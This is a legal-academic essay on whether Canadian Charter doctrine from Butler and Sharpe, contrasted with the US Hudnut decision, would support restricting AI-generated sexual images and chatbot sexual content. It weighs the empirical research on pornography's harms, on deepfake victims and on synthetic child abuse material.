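Bastarache drew together the considerations that affect deference in Thomson Newspapers and repeated them in Harper:

- the nature of the harm, and whether anybody can measure it;
- the vulnerability of the group the law protects;
- the public's own fears about the harm;
- the nature of the expression that the law restricts.

Some of the uncertainty about attitudinal harm from AI images will never go away, because researchers cannot ethically expose people to degrading material for years to see whether they assault someone. But some of it could be resolved, since AI providers keep records of what users request and a legislature could order them to share anonymised data with researchers. A court should defer less to Parliament when the missing evidence could be obtained but nobody has asked for it than when it cannot be obtained at all.

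A law against degrading images of women also protects a group that the Court has treated as vulnerable in this context. The argument for deference is weaker if the government says it is protecting adult users from their own chatbot conversations, because those users seem more like the voters in Thomson Newspapers, whom the Court trusted to look after themselves.

Public fear is useful evidence only for certain harms. The survey in Bryan was directly relevant because the alleged harm was a loss of confidence in elections, which pollsters can measure by asking people. A survey could similarly show that women feel less safe or less respected because of AI-generated pornography, which is part of the harm Sopinka described. A survey could not show that such material leads men to commit assaults, however many respondents believed it.

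On the last consideration, Butler's low ranking of commercial sexual material would help the government.

The form of the law also matters. In Irwin Toy, the Court suggested that it would be stricter when the state acts as the "singular antagonist" of an accused person, as in a prosecution, and more deferential when a legislature balances the claims of different groups. Under that distinction, courts should defer more to a civil duty on AI companies than to a prison sentence for a user. Butler complicates the distinction because Sopinka applied the deferential approach to a criminal offence.

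The government would also have to decide how far it can rely on research on older media. This seems reasonable for photorealistic images. Butler's theory concerns what viewers see, and a viewer who cannot tell a generated video from a filmed one will presumably respond to both in much the same way. Applying research on films to a companion chatbot that a person talks to every evening is a bigger leap. The effect might be stronger because the user takes part, or weaker because there is nothing to look at. A legislature could reasonably worry about either kind of material, but it would be relying on an analogy, and a court might expect some attempt to test it.

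A government with little evidence on the record could improve its position fairly easily by holding hearings, publishing the studies it relied on (including the unhelpful ones), and requiring Parliament to review the law after a few years. No ruling requires these steps, but they would show that lawmakers had exercised judgment, and they would avoid the suspicion that the government created in RJR-MacDonald by withholding documents.

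### The dispute over Butler's deference

Moon questions what Sopinka was deferring to. Parliament could not have weighed the social science in 1959, because the studies did not exist. The definition it passed does not mention degrading images of women. If the community's standards determine which material is harmful, as Sopinka also said, then Parliament never judged which material causes harm. Moon suspects that the Court used deference to avoid the harder task of arguing against the liberal view that the answer to bad speech is more speech.

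This objection is particularly strong if prosecutors apply section 163 to AI images, because the government would be asking a court to defer to Parliament on a technology that appeared six decades after the vote. A new statute would largely answer the objection if legislators had considered the evidence.

Cameron argues that the Court described the harm so broadly that the law was almost certain to be upheld. Preventing inequality is such a large aim that almost any restriction on sexist material will seem connected to it. McLachlin similarly said in RJR-MacDonald that courts should look at the purpose of the particular restriction rather than the wider problem behind it. Cameron also notes that Butler contains two ideas of harm. A court must find a risk of antisocial conduct to convict someone, but a threat to equality or women's self-worth was enough to uphold the law.

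She finds Sopinka inconsistent too. The dissent he had joined in Keegstra required a "strong and evident" connection between the ban on hate propaganda and its goal. It objected in part that prosecution gives bigots publicity and can turn them into martyrs. Sopinka said in Butler that this did not apply to pornographers. That distinction is fair, but it shows only that an obscenity law is less likely to backfire, not that it works.

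Crerar argues that the evidence about harm was merely conjectural, not conflicting in the sense Irwin Toy meant. He warns that Parliament "could always produce a study" to support an intrusive law. He also found that lower courts chose between the Canadian inquiries according to the result they wanted, citing the 1978 report to uphold the law and the Fraser Report to acquit. He adds that Irwin Toy concerned a provincial advertising rule, not a criminal ban.

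Butler's defenders start from LEAF's argument that pornography is itself sex discrimination. On this view, material that presents women as inferior already damages their equality, even if researchers have not linked a film to an assault. Benedet criticizes the Court for describing the harm too narrowly, which is almost the reverse of Cameron's criticism.

Defenders can also point out that requiring proof puts women at risk, because a court may strike down the law when the evidence is uncertain but the theory of harm is true. If the court instead upholds the law and the theory is false, people lose access to lawful fantasy, and artists and booksellers become too cautious. Legislators answer to both groups and can change the law when the evidence improves.

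That is a good reason to let Parliament act on incomplete evidence. It does not answer Moon's objection, because a court can defer only to a judgment that somebody has made. It also does not settle how much weight a court should give a small or doubtful benefit at the final step of the Oakes test, about which Sopinka said very little.

### Hudnut and the American alternative

An American court had already considered nearly the same theory of harm and reached the opposite result. In 1984 Indianapolis passed an ordinance based on the work of Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin. It defined pornography as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women", in pictures or words, and allowed women to bring complaints against people who made or sold it. Booksellers and others challenged it in American Booksellers Association v Hudnut.

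The federal appeals court struck the ordinance down in 1985, even though Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "we accept the premises of this legislation", including the premise that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it. He acknowledged that the studies conflicted, but said that judges must accept a legislature's resolution of disputed empirical questions. On the question of harm, his approach was at least as deferential as Butler.

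Easterbrook then held that the harm made no difference. If pornography changes how men see women, that "simply demonstrates the power of pornography as speech". The First Amendment protects racist propaganda and violent television, which also shape people's beliefs. The ordinance allowed sexually explicit material that showed women as equals and penalised material that showed them as subordinate, so the city was favouring one view of women. The US Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1986 without giving reasons.

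Supporters of the ordinance replied that pornography works by something more like conditioning rather than persuasion. It associates domination with arousal, so a viewer cannot weigh it up and reject it as he might a political pamphlet. Easterbrook answered that much of culture works on people in this way, including advertising and religious ceremony, and that a government with power over all such influences would have to prove very little before censoring something. His answer has some force against Butler, since Sopinka never explained how an image changes a viewer's attitudes, but less against a narrow law, because a court can let the state act against one kind of influence without letting it control the rest.

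Sopinka's approach has some support in American law. In Paris Adult Theatre I v Slaton (1973), which he cited in Butler, the US Supreme Court let Georgia act against obscene films without conclusive proof that they caused antisocial behaviour. American courts allow this because they treat obscenity as outside the First Amendment. They define obscenity largely by sexual explicitness, offensiveness and lack of serious value, rather than by what it implies about women. An American legislature therefore has more freedom to ban sexual material for being offensive than for promoting inequality. In Canada, a threat to equality may justify a ban, but offence alone does not.

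For a law against degrading AI images, the choice between the Canadian and American approaches would matter more than any new study of harm. A Canadian government could strengthen its case with better research, but under Hudnut, an American city's law that singled out images for their view of women would fail even if the city fully proved that such images cause harm by changing attitudes.

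## What the evidence on harm shows

In Canada, a government may be able to restrict expression if it has a reasonable basis for fearing harm, so inconclusive studies still matter. People make several claims about the harm from AI-generated sexual material. One, the theory behind Butler, is that the material causes harm by changing attitudes. Another is that a sexual deepfake injures the person it shows. Material depicting children raises further concerns, including the use of images of real abuse. Others argue that synthetic material prevents harm by replacing material made with real people.

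These claims support different laws, and evidence for one is often useless for another. Evidence that violent films make men more hostile to women may be a reason to restrict violent AI images of invented people, but it doesn't show whether a woman suffers when a former classmate makes a fake nude of her.

### The experiments of Butler's time

From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers ran laboratory experiments to test whether pornography causes aggression. They randomly assigned volunteers to watch pornography or something else, then measured how aggressive they were. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups was probably due to the films and not to the kind of person who chooses to watch them. Newspapers followed this work closely. Benedet cites a New York Times headline from September 1980, "Violent Pornography Elevates Aggression, Researchers Say".

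*The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (Dowling and Doherty, 2025) describes an early explanation called excitation transfer. A film leaves the viewer physically aroused, and if someone provokes him, he may experience that arousal as anger. Several experiments testing this found that pornography made aggressive responses more likely only among people who had been provoked before they watched it. This short-lived effect differs from the change in beliefs that Sopinka had in mind.

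In 1995 Allen, D'Alessio and Brezgel combined the experiments and found that watching pornography, especially violent pornography, increased non-sexual aggression, intentions to commit sexual violence and attitudes that support it. But when they combined studies from outside the laboratory, they found no link between pornography use and attitudes supporting sexual violence. Hald, Malamuth and Yuen reworked that part of the analysis in 2010 and did find a link, again mainly for violent material.

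The experimenters could not ethically measure real assaults, so they recorded what a volunteer said he might do, or how he treated their accomplice in a staged task. They usually did this soon after he had watched one film or a short series of films.

Benedet, by contrast, argues that public debate reduced the feminist case to whether pornography causes men to rape, as though the question were what makes otherwise egalitarian men violent. Writers such as Robin Morgan and Andrea Dworkin were asking how pornography shapes men's idea of normal sex. Laboratory experiments can hardly test that, because the control group grew up in the same culture.

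### Reviews that disagree

Much of the later argument concerns meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one average. Some report a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Others report g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016) concluded in *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* that people who use more pornography commit more acts of sexual aggression. Ferguson and Hartley (2022) were much more sceptical of this link in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*. Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2021) looked at a wider range of media in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts*. The newest and largest review, *Misogynous messages in the media increase hostility to women* (Nater,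 Felber, Lücke and colleagues, 2026), covers many kinds of demeaning content, from pornography to song lyrics.

| Review | Studies combined | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 22 studies of the general population in several countries | r = .28 for acts of sexual aggression | A correlation cannot show whether pornography caused the aggression |
| Burnay and colleagues | 166 experiments and surveys, 124,236 people | r = .25 for violent sexualized media, .15 for non-violent | Treats advertisements with scantily clad women and hard-core pornography as one field |
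| Ferguson and Hartley | More than 50 experiments, surveys and population studies | No link for non-violent pornography, a weak one for violent | Many of the underlying studies had poor methods |
| Nater and colleagues | 257 experiments and surveys, 132,933 people | g = 0.26 for hostility to women | Results vary enormously from study to study |

The effect sizes are on different scales. A g of 0.26 corresponds to an r of about .13, so Nater and colleagues report a smaller average effect than Wright and colleagues, although they measured hostility in general and not only sexual aggression. A g of 0.26 means that the average person exposed to misogynous media was more hostile to women than about 60 percent of people who were not exposed.

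Wright's and Ferguson's teams disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Both found that people who watch violent pornography are somewhat more likely to be sexually aggressive, but Ferguson and Hartley doubted that this meant much. Journals tend to publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates any average. Dowling and Doherty report that when Ferguson and Hartley corrected for this, the average link for violent pornography in surveys taken at a single point in time fell just below the level they had chosen as large enough to matter. Ferguson and Hartley also found that better-designed studies tended to show weaker links, and that studies that cited the literature one-sidedly tended to show stronger ones.

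These are good reasons for caution, but an effect just below a chosen threshold hardly differs from one just above it. Hartley's university, UTSA, announced that the findings suggest "no connection between pornography consumption and sexual violence" (UTSA, 2020). That goes further than the paper, which reported a weak correlation for violent pornography and said the evidence could not explain it.

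The effects that Nater and colleagues averaged also vary widely. They estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.52, a fairly large drop in hostility, and 1.04, a very large rise. If the effects follow a bell curve, exposure would not increase hostility in roughly a quarter of settings. A government could fairly cite this review as evidence that misogynous media makes people more hostile on average, but not as evidence about any particular type of image.

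### The missing evidence on degrading material

Courts most need evidence on Butler's middle category, material that is degrading but not violent, and most studies were not designed to examine it. Researchers usually compare violent with non-violent pornography and often leave both terms vague. According to Dowling and Doherty, survey participants may therefore count scenes meant to humiliate or degrade as non-violent. The "non-violent" group then combines material that may be obscene under Butler with ordinary explicit sex that is not. If only the degrading material caused harm, the average for the whole group would understate that harm.

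Nater and colleagues used categories closer to Butler's. They found an effect of 0.29 for humiliating content and 0.21 for pornographic content, with similar results for men and women. Violent content that was easily recognisable as anti-women had an effect of 0.38 on men and almost none on women. Of all the findings in these reviews, the figure for humiliating content best supports Butler's middle category, but it isn't a direct test, because an advertisement or a music video can humiliate women without being sexually explicit. Some experiments have compared the types directly. In one, people who watched degrading pornography expressed more hostile sexism afterwards than people who watched erotica.

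### Surveys, laboratories and crime statistics

Dowling and Doherty's own research for the Australian Institute of Criminology shows why the same data can support opposite headlines. They analysed an online survey in which 1,915 heterosexual men aged 20 to 45 reported what pornography they had deliberately watched more than a year earlier and whether they had committed sexual violence in the past year. About one in eight said they had committed sexual violence in that year.

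Among men who had watched violent pornography, 19.1 percent had recently committed sexual violence, compared with 7.6 percent of men who had not. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as self-control, abusive friends and earlier sexual violence, the gap shrank from 11.5 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. For pornography in general, the link was not significant even before the adjustment.

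After adjustment, watching violent pornography more often was still associated with a higher probability of having recently committed sexual violence. The estimated probability rose from 11.5 percent for men who never watched it to 20.6 percent for those who watched it several times a day. That is 91 more perpetrators per 1,000 men, but it compares the two ends of the scale, and only about 1 percent of the sample watched that often. For men who watched it once a month or less, the estimate was 12.7 percent, or 12 more perpetrators per 1,000 than for those who never did.

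The survey also comes close to testing the theory in Butler that images change attitudes and attitudes change behaviour. It measured hostile sexism and a detached, promiscuous approach to sex, which together accounted for a little under half of the association between frequent viewing of violent material and sexual violence. This would be useful to a prosecutor seeking evidence of both links required by Labaye.

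The survey's findings would not settle the matter. The men reported their attitudes and their violence at the same time, so some may have become hostile to women after assaulting one. If pornography contributed to a man's earlier violence, controlling for that violence may also have hidden part of a real effect. One of the two panels that supplied participants had a completion rate of 2.2 percent, and the men who finished may not be typical.

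Surveys of this kind can show a link between violent pornography and aggression even if the films have no effect, because aggressive men may choose to watch them. Researchers call this selection. Studies that follow people over time partly guard against it. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* reports that Wright and colleagues found a weaker link in those studies than in surveys that questioned people once. They also found a stronger link for verbal sexual aggression than for physical aggression, so their average should not be read as a figure for assaults.

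Recent surveys also leave it unclear whether pornography causes sexual violence. *Drug-Facilitated Sexual Assault Pornography and Sexual Violence While Partying* (2026), a study of 1,521 young people, linked the use of sexually violent pornography both to committing drug-facilitated sexual assault and to being a victim of it. It is hard to see how watching pornography would cause someone else to drug the viewer. A shared cause, perhaps going to many risky parties, seems more likely to explain at least part of the pattern.

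Crime statistics seem to contradict most surveys. Kutchinsky (1991) compared pornography use with recorded sexual offences in the 1970s and found that offences held steady or fell in Denmark, Sweden and Germany, but not in the United States. Later researchers found that offence rates fell as pornography spread in Japan, Hong Kong, the Czech Republic and eventually the United States. *The pleasure is momentary…the expense damnable* (2009), an earlier review by Ferguson and Hartley, covers the United States.

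If pornography strongly increased sexual violence, one might expect these statistics to show it, but they cannot rule out a small effect. Suppose pornography added 5 assaults for every 100 in a country, while better policing and greater equality between men and women prevented 30. Recorded assaults would fall by a quarter even though pornography was causing some of them. The trends also concern the availability of all pornography, most of which may be harmless even if violent pornography is not.

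The three methods therefore measure different things. Laboratory experiments can show that a film caused a reaction, but not that the reaction leads to an assault. Surveys cover real assaults but don't establish their cause, and crime statistics cover whole countries in which many other things are changing. On balance, frequent viewing of violent pornography probably contributes slightly to some men's sexual violence. The evidence that ordinary explicit material does so is much weaker.

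Some of the variation may come from differences among viewers. In the confluence model, a psychological theory of sexual aggression, pornography adds to the risk in men who already dislike women and approach sex impersonally. Dowling and Doherty's results only partly fit this model. The link with frequent viewing of violent pornography was about twice as steep among men with a history of sexual violence, though that estimate was less certain. But attitudes explained almost none of the link. Dowling and Doherty suggest that device filters, probation conditions and treatment for high-risk men could be at least as important as measures for everybody.

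### AI images and companion chat

Few studies appear to directly test AI-generated sexual images or sexual conversations with a chatbot, and the large reviews do not supply the missing evidence. The University of Bern's *Consumption of misogynistic media content increases negative reactions towards women* (2026), a summary of Nater and colleagues' work, lists media including films, video games, magazines and social media, but has no separate category for generated images or chatbots.

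Zhang, Jin and Zheng (2026), in *The Association Between Pornography Use and Interpersonal Online Sexual Activity*, found a moderate correlation between pornography use and activities such as sexual messaging, and a significant correlation with online sexual violence. But their definition of interpersonal online sexual activity requires at least one other person, so it excludes a user alone with a companion chatbot.

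For images of invented people, the closest comparison may be hentai, drawn pornography in the style of Japanese comics. *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths* examines whether false beliefs about rape connect hentai use to sexually aggressive strategies among college students. Like other surveys, it cannot establish cause. Hentai is also visibly drawn, so it is a poor guide to the effects of photorealistic images.

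The link between pornography and harm might depend a good deal on how realistic viewers think pornography is. De Roos and Ferrando (2025), in *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, surveyed 686 university students in the Netherlands, a little over a third of them men. Among the men, viewing violent pornography was associated with a higher risk of committing sexual violence, and the association was stronger among those who thought pornography was realistic. It is unclear how this applies to AI-generated material. A convincing AI video may seem as realistic as a filmed one, but a viewer who wrote the prompt knows that nobody did what it shows.

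There is some theoretical reason to worry about text as well. Burnay and colleagues explain media effects partly through scripts, which are mental outlines of how people behave in a given situation. People can learn scripts by watching others, through direct experience or by imagining a sequence of events. A user who regularly role-plays a sexual assault with a chatbot is rehearsing a script in detail. It is unknown whether he will carry it into real life, and readers of violent novels also imagine violence without apparently becoming dangerous.

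Researchers could resolve some of this quite cheaply by showing volunteers the same degrading picture, telling half that it was a photograph and half that a model had generated it, and comparing the two groups' attitudes immediately and a month later. This would raise no ethical problems beyond those of the older experiments.

### Injury to people shown in deepfakes

Evidence on harm to the people depicted in sexual deepfakes is more direct, because researchers can ask them what happened. Dunn reviews this research in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes* (2024).

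The most useful study she describes, by Henry and colleagues, covered many kinds of image-based sexual abuse, including altered images. Relatively few participants had been depicted in altered images, but they reported much the same harms as people whose genuine images had been shared. They described damaged relationships, isolation, lost trust and a continuing fear that the abuse would happen again. Some said they suffered again each time someone shared or viewed the pictures. Most participants found image-based abuse harmful, while a smaller group were indifferent or found it funny or flattering.

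The study's main weakness for this purpose is its small number of deepfake victims. It can show that serious injury happens, but it gives only a rough idea of how often or how severely. People who have suffered most may also be more willing to take part in research on abuse, while those who never discover that a fake exists cannot report it. Dunn notes that large-scale research was still lagging in 2024, although she considers the evidence from victims' accounts abundant. She describes emotional, reputational, professional and financial harm.

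Online counts measure the size of the trade better than the total number of victims, since one celebrity may appear in hundreds of videos and a fake passed around a school may never reach a public site. Wired reported that an independent researcher had found nearly 250,000 sexual deepfake videos uploaded to 35 popular sites over seven years, more than 100,000 of them in 2023 alone. In 2020, users of a single "nudifying" app, which turns pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, had targeted about 100,000 people.

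How researchers collect their data also affects who appears to be a victim. The people in publicly posted deepfakes are almost all women. But noticeable numbers of men also said someone had made such images of them in two cross-country surveys, one by Umbach and colleagues of more than 16,000 people in ten countries and another by Flynn and colleagues. Dunn suggests that images of men are less likely to be posted publicly. Both surveys found that men were more likely than women to make and watch sexual deepfakes.

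Other researchers have studied public opinion. Most of Umbach's participants considered it harmful to make and share deepfakes without consent. Kugler and Pace found that Americans judged distributing a sexual deepfake highly blameworthy even when it was clearly labelled as fake. In two British studies, Fido and colleagues found that participants saw more harm in sharing a deepfake than in keeping it for private use, and more when they knew the person than when the target was a celebrity.

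Public opinion cannot measure an injury, and people who have never been targeted may overestimate or underestimate it. But public opinion is relevant to reputation, which depends on what other people think. Kugler and Pace's result also suggests that most people think labelling the material as fake does not remove the wrong.

Some creators and researchers say these images do no real harm. The philosopher Carl Öhman compares them to sexual fantasy, which few people think the law should punish. Dunn replies that a fantasy stays in one person's mind, whereas a deepfake exists in the world and takes control away from the person it shows. Her reply is strongest when someone shares the image or tells the victim about it. If the image stays on one computer and the victim never learns of it, she has no experience of it to report in the surveys, and the argument has to rest on her right to control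 her own likeness and on the risk of a leak.

### Material that depicts children

In Sharpe, its 2001 decision on possessing child pornography, the Supreme Court identified several ways the material causes harm, summarised by Childlight (2025), a child-protection research institute. Making the material can involve the abuse of a real child, whose images then continue to circulate. The material can also make abuse seem normal to viewers, encourage fantasies that lead to abuse, and help an abuser groom a child. Only the harm of production necessarily requires a real child. The Court considered explicit materials potentially "harmful whether or not they depict actual children".

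Sexual images of children made with AI can still involve real children. Dunn cites a December 2023 Associated Press article about a study that found image generators were being trained on explicit photographs of children. If a model was trained on such photographs, even its picture of an invented child may depend on past abuse. A deepfake usually places one person's face on existing footage, so a single video can exploit both the child whose face is used and the child in the original footage. In 2023 a Quebec court imposed a prison sentence of more than three years on a man who had used deepfake technology to make videos of children being sexually assaulted.

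This part of the argument is strong because it does not depend on what viewers do next. A child whose photograph is reused suffers an injury similar to that of an adult in a deepfake, and probably a worse one if the original image recorded abuse. It remains uncertain how many models used such images and how much the images contributed to any particular output.

Another argument is that investigators who cannot tell a generated picture from a photograph may spend days looking for a victim who does not exist while a real child waits for help. The Supreme Court had already observed in Sharpe that technology could make the two hard to distinguish. Canadian internet services must report tips about websites that may contain child sexual abuse material to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and must tell the police if they believe someone has used their service to commit an offence involving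 such material. Measuring the burden on investigators would require knowing how many of these reports concern synthetic images and how long it takes to identify them. Childlight's report supports the concern but does not measure the burden, because Childlight reviewed statutes and court decisions, not police workloads.

The effect on offending is much less certain. Childlight describes a sharp dispute over whether synthetic material might divert potential offenders or could be a step towards abusing real children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse images, has raised the second concern. Childlight favours clear prohibitions, but the dispute it describes is about possible effects.

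Research on adult pornography cannot settle the point. Dowling and Doherty explicitly excluded child abuse material from their review. They cite Mellor and Duff's 2019 review of sexual offenders, which found no clear link between pornography use and recorded sexual offending overall, though such use might predict reoffending among high-risk offenders.

Studying this group is also unusually difficult. Researchers can interview convicted abusers and may find that many had viewed such material. To know whether viewing raised the risk of abuse, they would also need to compare them with viewers who never abused a child. Those viewers have a strong reason to stay hidden because possession is usually a crime.

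### Whether synthetic material replaces the real kind

The claim that synthetic material is a substitute can mean two things. One is that a person who might otherwise commit an assault may look at generated pictures instead. The other is that generated pictures may satisfy viewers, so that fewer people perform in pornography or are abused to make it.

The falling crime rates in Denmark, Japan and elsewhere are the main evidence that pornography diverts offenders. Ferguson and Hartley take these trends to show that wider availability is associated with less sexual aggression. But the same rival explanations apply. Nearly all of the material was also presumably made with real people, so the trends could not show what happens when viewers switch to synthetic images. The experiments offer little support for diversion either. If watching pornography reliably reduced aggression, volunteers assigned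 to watch it should have become less aggressive, but the reviewers found a small average increase or no clear change.

The claim about production needs different evidence, such as the number of performers hired, sales of filmed pornography, or individual users' viewing habits before and after they gained access to a generator. The reviews measure none of these. The counts of deepfake websites show that synthetic material has grown quickly, but not that it has displaced other material.

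The answer may also depend on the kind of synthetic material. A face-swapped video cannot fully replace performers because it needs their footage, and they may never have agreed to its reuse. A wholly synthetic image needs no new performer, so it could more plausibly reduce future production, although real people still had to supply the pictures from which the model learned.

Even if generated videos replace some filmed ones, they could increase one harm while reducing another. Suppose a viewer who used to watch ten filmed videos a month now watches six, along with twenty generated ones. His demand for performers has fallen by 40 percent, but he is watching more than twice as much pornography. If the generated videos are violent and the Australian link between viewing frequency and sexual violence reflects a real effect, the total amount he watches matters more than whether the videos are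 filmed or generated.

Replacing real people with generated images is also not clearly a benefit in every case. It clearly would be if it spared a child from abuse. An adult who performs willingly might object to losing her income to an image generator, while critics who regard the industry as exploitative would welcome the change.

### Grading the evidence

There is strong evidence that sexual deepfakes injure the people they depict. Victims describe the harm themselves, it resembles the well-documented harm from genuine images, and the image causes it fairly directly. Estimates of how common the harm is are weaker. The evidence best supports rules based on consent and does not justify banning images of people who do not exist.

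The evidence of attitudinal harm is contested. It is strongest for frequent viewing of violent material, where studies using several methods point to a small effect, and weakest for ordinary explicit sex. Degrading material falls in between, mainly because so few researchers have studied it separately. A legislature could reasonably rely on this evidence to restrict violent images, including wholly synthetic ones that look like photographs. Restrictions on degrading images would be harder to justify, and sexual chat with an AI system has barely been studied.

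For material depicting children, the strength of the evidence depends on the type of harm. The evidence is strong where a model or deepfake uses images of real children. A burden on investigators is plausible but poorly measured. The effect of wholly synthetic material on offending is disputed, and there is very little direct evidence on either side. A legislature may still choose to act because the possible harm is so grave.

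Almost no one has tested the claim that synthetic material replaces material made with real people, so a provider could not honestly advertise its image generator as a way to prevent abuse. But a challenger in a Charter case could ask why the government had never tried to find out whether banning synthetic images would send some viewers back to real ones.

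## How far a ban may reach: private creation, invented people and minimal impairment

A government may have enough evidence to restrict some sexual material and still fail the minimal impairment step of the Oakes test by restricting too much of it. For AI-generated material, the hardest cases are images of invented people and images that only the user sees.

### Why the obscenity law passed in Butler

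Sopinka did not ask Parliament for the mildest law imaginable. In the extracts reproduced by York University, he wrote that a scheme need not be "perfect" if it is properly tailored. He also quoted Irwin Toy, where the Court had refused to make legislatures choose "the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". He then gave four reasons why the definition of obscenity met this standard:

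1. It leaves explicit material alone if the material is neither violent nor degrading.
2. It does not cover work with scientific, artistic or literary merit, and courts must apply the artistic defence generously.
3. Parliament had tried to write a more explicit definition and had not managed it. Sopinka thought any attempt to list every kind of obscenity was "destined to fail".
4. The offence does not extend to using or viewing obscene material in private.

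The third reason was the weakest, and it would not help justify a new statute. Robertson reports that certain groups strongly opposed the reform attempts of 1986 and 1988, so their failure may have had more to do with politics than with drafting. In 2026 Parliament wrote an offence that names one kind of sexual content, depictions of bestiality, which suggests that precise drafting is possible for at least parts of the problem.

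Sopinka qualified the fourth reason by saying that the section did not cover private use "with the possible exception of subs. 1", which was not in issue. Subsection (1) makes it an offence to make obscene material as well as to publish or distribute it. He therefore left open whether a person commits an offence by making an obscene picture at home and showing it to nobody. This question hardly mattered in 1992, when a realistic film required a camera and at least one willing performer, but an image generator requires neither.

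### Restricted access, education and the final balance

Some interveners argued that Parliament could have used milder measures, such as limits on when, where and how shops sold pornography. Sopinka called this "untenable". He wrote that if Parliament had reasonably concluded that the material was harmful, allowing it under tighter conditions would be inconsistent, because the harm would remain the same.

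Sopinka's argument is not quite right for attitudinal harm, which depends on people seeing the material. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town would watch a degrading film if every shop stocked it, but only 300 if a single adults-only shop did. If the film changes the attitudes of one viewer in fifty, the restriction reduces the number of people affected from 20 to 6. The argument works better for the other harm he mentioned, the degradation many women feel as "victims" of obscenity's message. A woman may feel degraded whenever the state permits the trade, however few shops take part.

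A government defending a ban on AI images would face the same argument about age checks, warning labels and limits on advertising. It could cite Butler, but since RJR-MacDonald, the 1995 tobacco case, it would also have to explain why these milder measures would be less effective.

Interveners also suggested spending on shelters for abused women, police training, education, and counselling that encourages rape victims to press charges. Sopinka answered these proposals better, arguing that most of them deal with violence after hostile attitudes have formed, whereas the obscenity law tries to control images that help form those attitudes. He saw education and legislation as complementary and found nothing in the Charter that required Parliament to choose between them. But almost any ban can complement a school programme, so the government still has to show what the ban adds.

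He dealt with the final balance in two short paragraphs. The limit covered only the distribution of violent or degrading material, which he placed far from the core of free expression and described as mainly commercial. He weighed this limit against the law's aim of avoiding harm and promoting equality, non-violence and respect. He did not estimate how much harm the law would prevent, or weigh the risk that booksellers would become too cautious. Distribution and profit both helped the state's case, and neither is present when someone generates an image for private use.

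### Imaginary children in R v Sharpe

The Supreme Court considered private material nine years later. In 1993 Parliament had made it a crime merely to possess child pornography, which federal law now calls child sexual abuse and exploitation material. Customs officers seized John Robin Sharpe's computer discs of stories, and police later took books, manuscripts, stories and photographs from his home. Prosecutors charged him with possession and with possession for distribution or sale, but he challenged only the ban on simple possession.

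The trial judge struck the ban down, and the British Columbia Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. One appeal judge wrote that making it a crime simply to possess expressive material "bears the hallmark of tyranny". In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed with that view. Six upheld the law with two exceptions, and three would have upheld it without any. The Court sent Sharpe back for trial, where a judge convicted him over photographs and acquitted him over his own stories.

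The offence covers visual representations of a "person" who is, or is depicted as, under eighteen. Chief Justice McLachlin held that this includes a person who does not exist, so the ban extends to drawings, cartoons and "computer generated composites". She relied on the evidence of harm, the difficulty of telling real children from synthetic ones, and Parliament's purpose of targeting material that poses a reasoned risk of harm to children.

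The court applies an objective test, asking whether a reasonable observer would see the person as under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity, regardless of what the maker intended. If a user asks an image generator for a woman of twenty-five and receives a figure who looks fourteen, the picture may meet the definition despite the age in the prompt, but the prosecution must still prove a guilty state of mind.

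Parliament had also provided defences, including one for artistic merit, which McLachlin interpreted so broadly that any real artistic value, however small, was enough. In 2005 Parliament replaced the artistic merit defence with a narrower one for material that has a legitimate purpose, such as art, and poses no undue risk of harm to people under eighteen.

### The harms the Court accepted

The trial judge in Sharpe required scientific proof that possessing the material harms children. McLachlin held that this standard was too strict and applied the one from Butler, a reasoned apprehension of harm. The Crown argued that the ban would reduce abuse in five ways. The last two columns of the table apply those arguments to images the Court was not asked about.

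| The Crown's argument | Evidence in Sharpe | AI image of an invented child | Degrading AI image of an invented adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material makes abuse seem normal to those who possess it | Scientific evidence "not strong", but sufficient | Applies | A similar claim exists, on contested evidence |
| It fuels fantasies that lead to offences | Studies conflicted | Applies | A similar claim exists, on contested evidence |
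| Possession charges lead police to producers and distributors | A detective's testimony, which the Court treated as a side benefit | Applies less, since there may be no abused child to find | Applies very little |
| Abusers use it to groom children | Clear and uncontradicted | Applies | No close equivalent |
| Producers abuse children to make it | Conclusive | Does not apply, unless the model learned from images of abuse | Does not apply |

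Some of the studies on fantasies before the trial judge suggested that pornography might reduce abuse by giving potential offenders a substitute. He could not say whether it increased harm overall. McLachlin replied that disagreement among scientists did not defeat the law, because human behaviour is complex and Parliament need not offer firmer proof than the subject allows. A government therefore does not fail the rational connection step merely because synthetic material might replace real material. It would need a better answer in the final balance, because a law that increased abuse would have no benefit to weigh against its limit on expression.

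The strongest evidence in Sharpe concerned grooming and the abuse of children during production. Neither harm has a close equivalent when the image shows an invented adult. The case for banning such images would depend on their effects on attitudes and fantasies, where the evidence was weakest even for images of children. McLachlin wrote that the government had not tried to justify the law by its effect on attitudes in society at large, and she treated any improvement in those attitudes as an incidental benefit.

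The three other judges, L'Heureux-Dubé, Gonthier and Bastarache, would have gone much further. They thought this material violates children's dignity by existing, even if nobody distributes it, and that judges can infer attitudinal harm from its degrading content. They focused on an image's message, regardless of how it was made. A government that wanted to ban private synthetic images of adults would find this opinion far more useful than McLachlin's, but a majority of the court did not join it.

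### The two exceptions for private material

McLachlin found that the ban also covered two kinds of material with little connection to harm, and she read an exception into the law for each. Reading in means a court adds words to a statute to fix a constitutional defect without striking it down.

The first exception covers any writing or picture, such as a diary or drawing, "created by the accused alone, and held by the accused alone", exclusively for personal use. The second covers visual recordings that the accused made or appears in, as long as they show only lawful sexual activity and everyone involved keeps them private. It would protect a teenage couple who took explicit photographs of themselves together, provided both consented and neither showed the pictures to anyone else.

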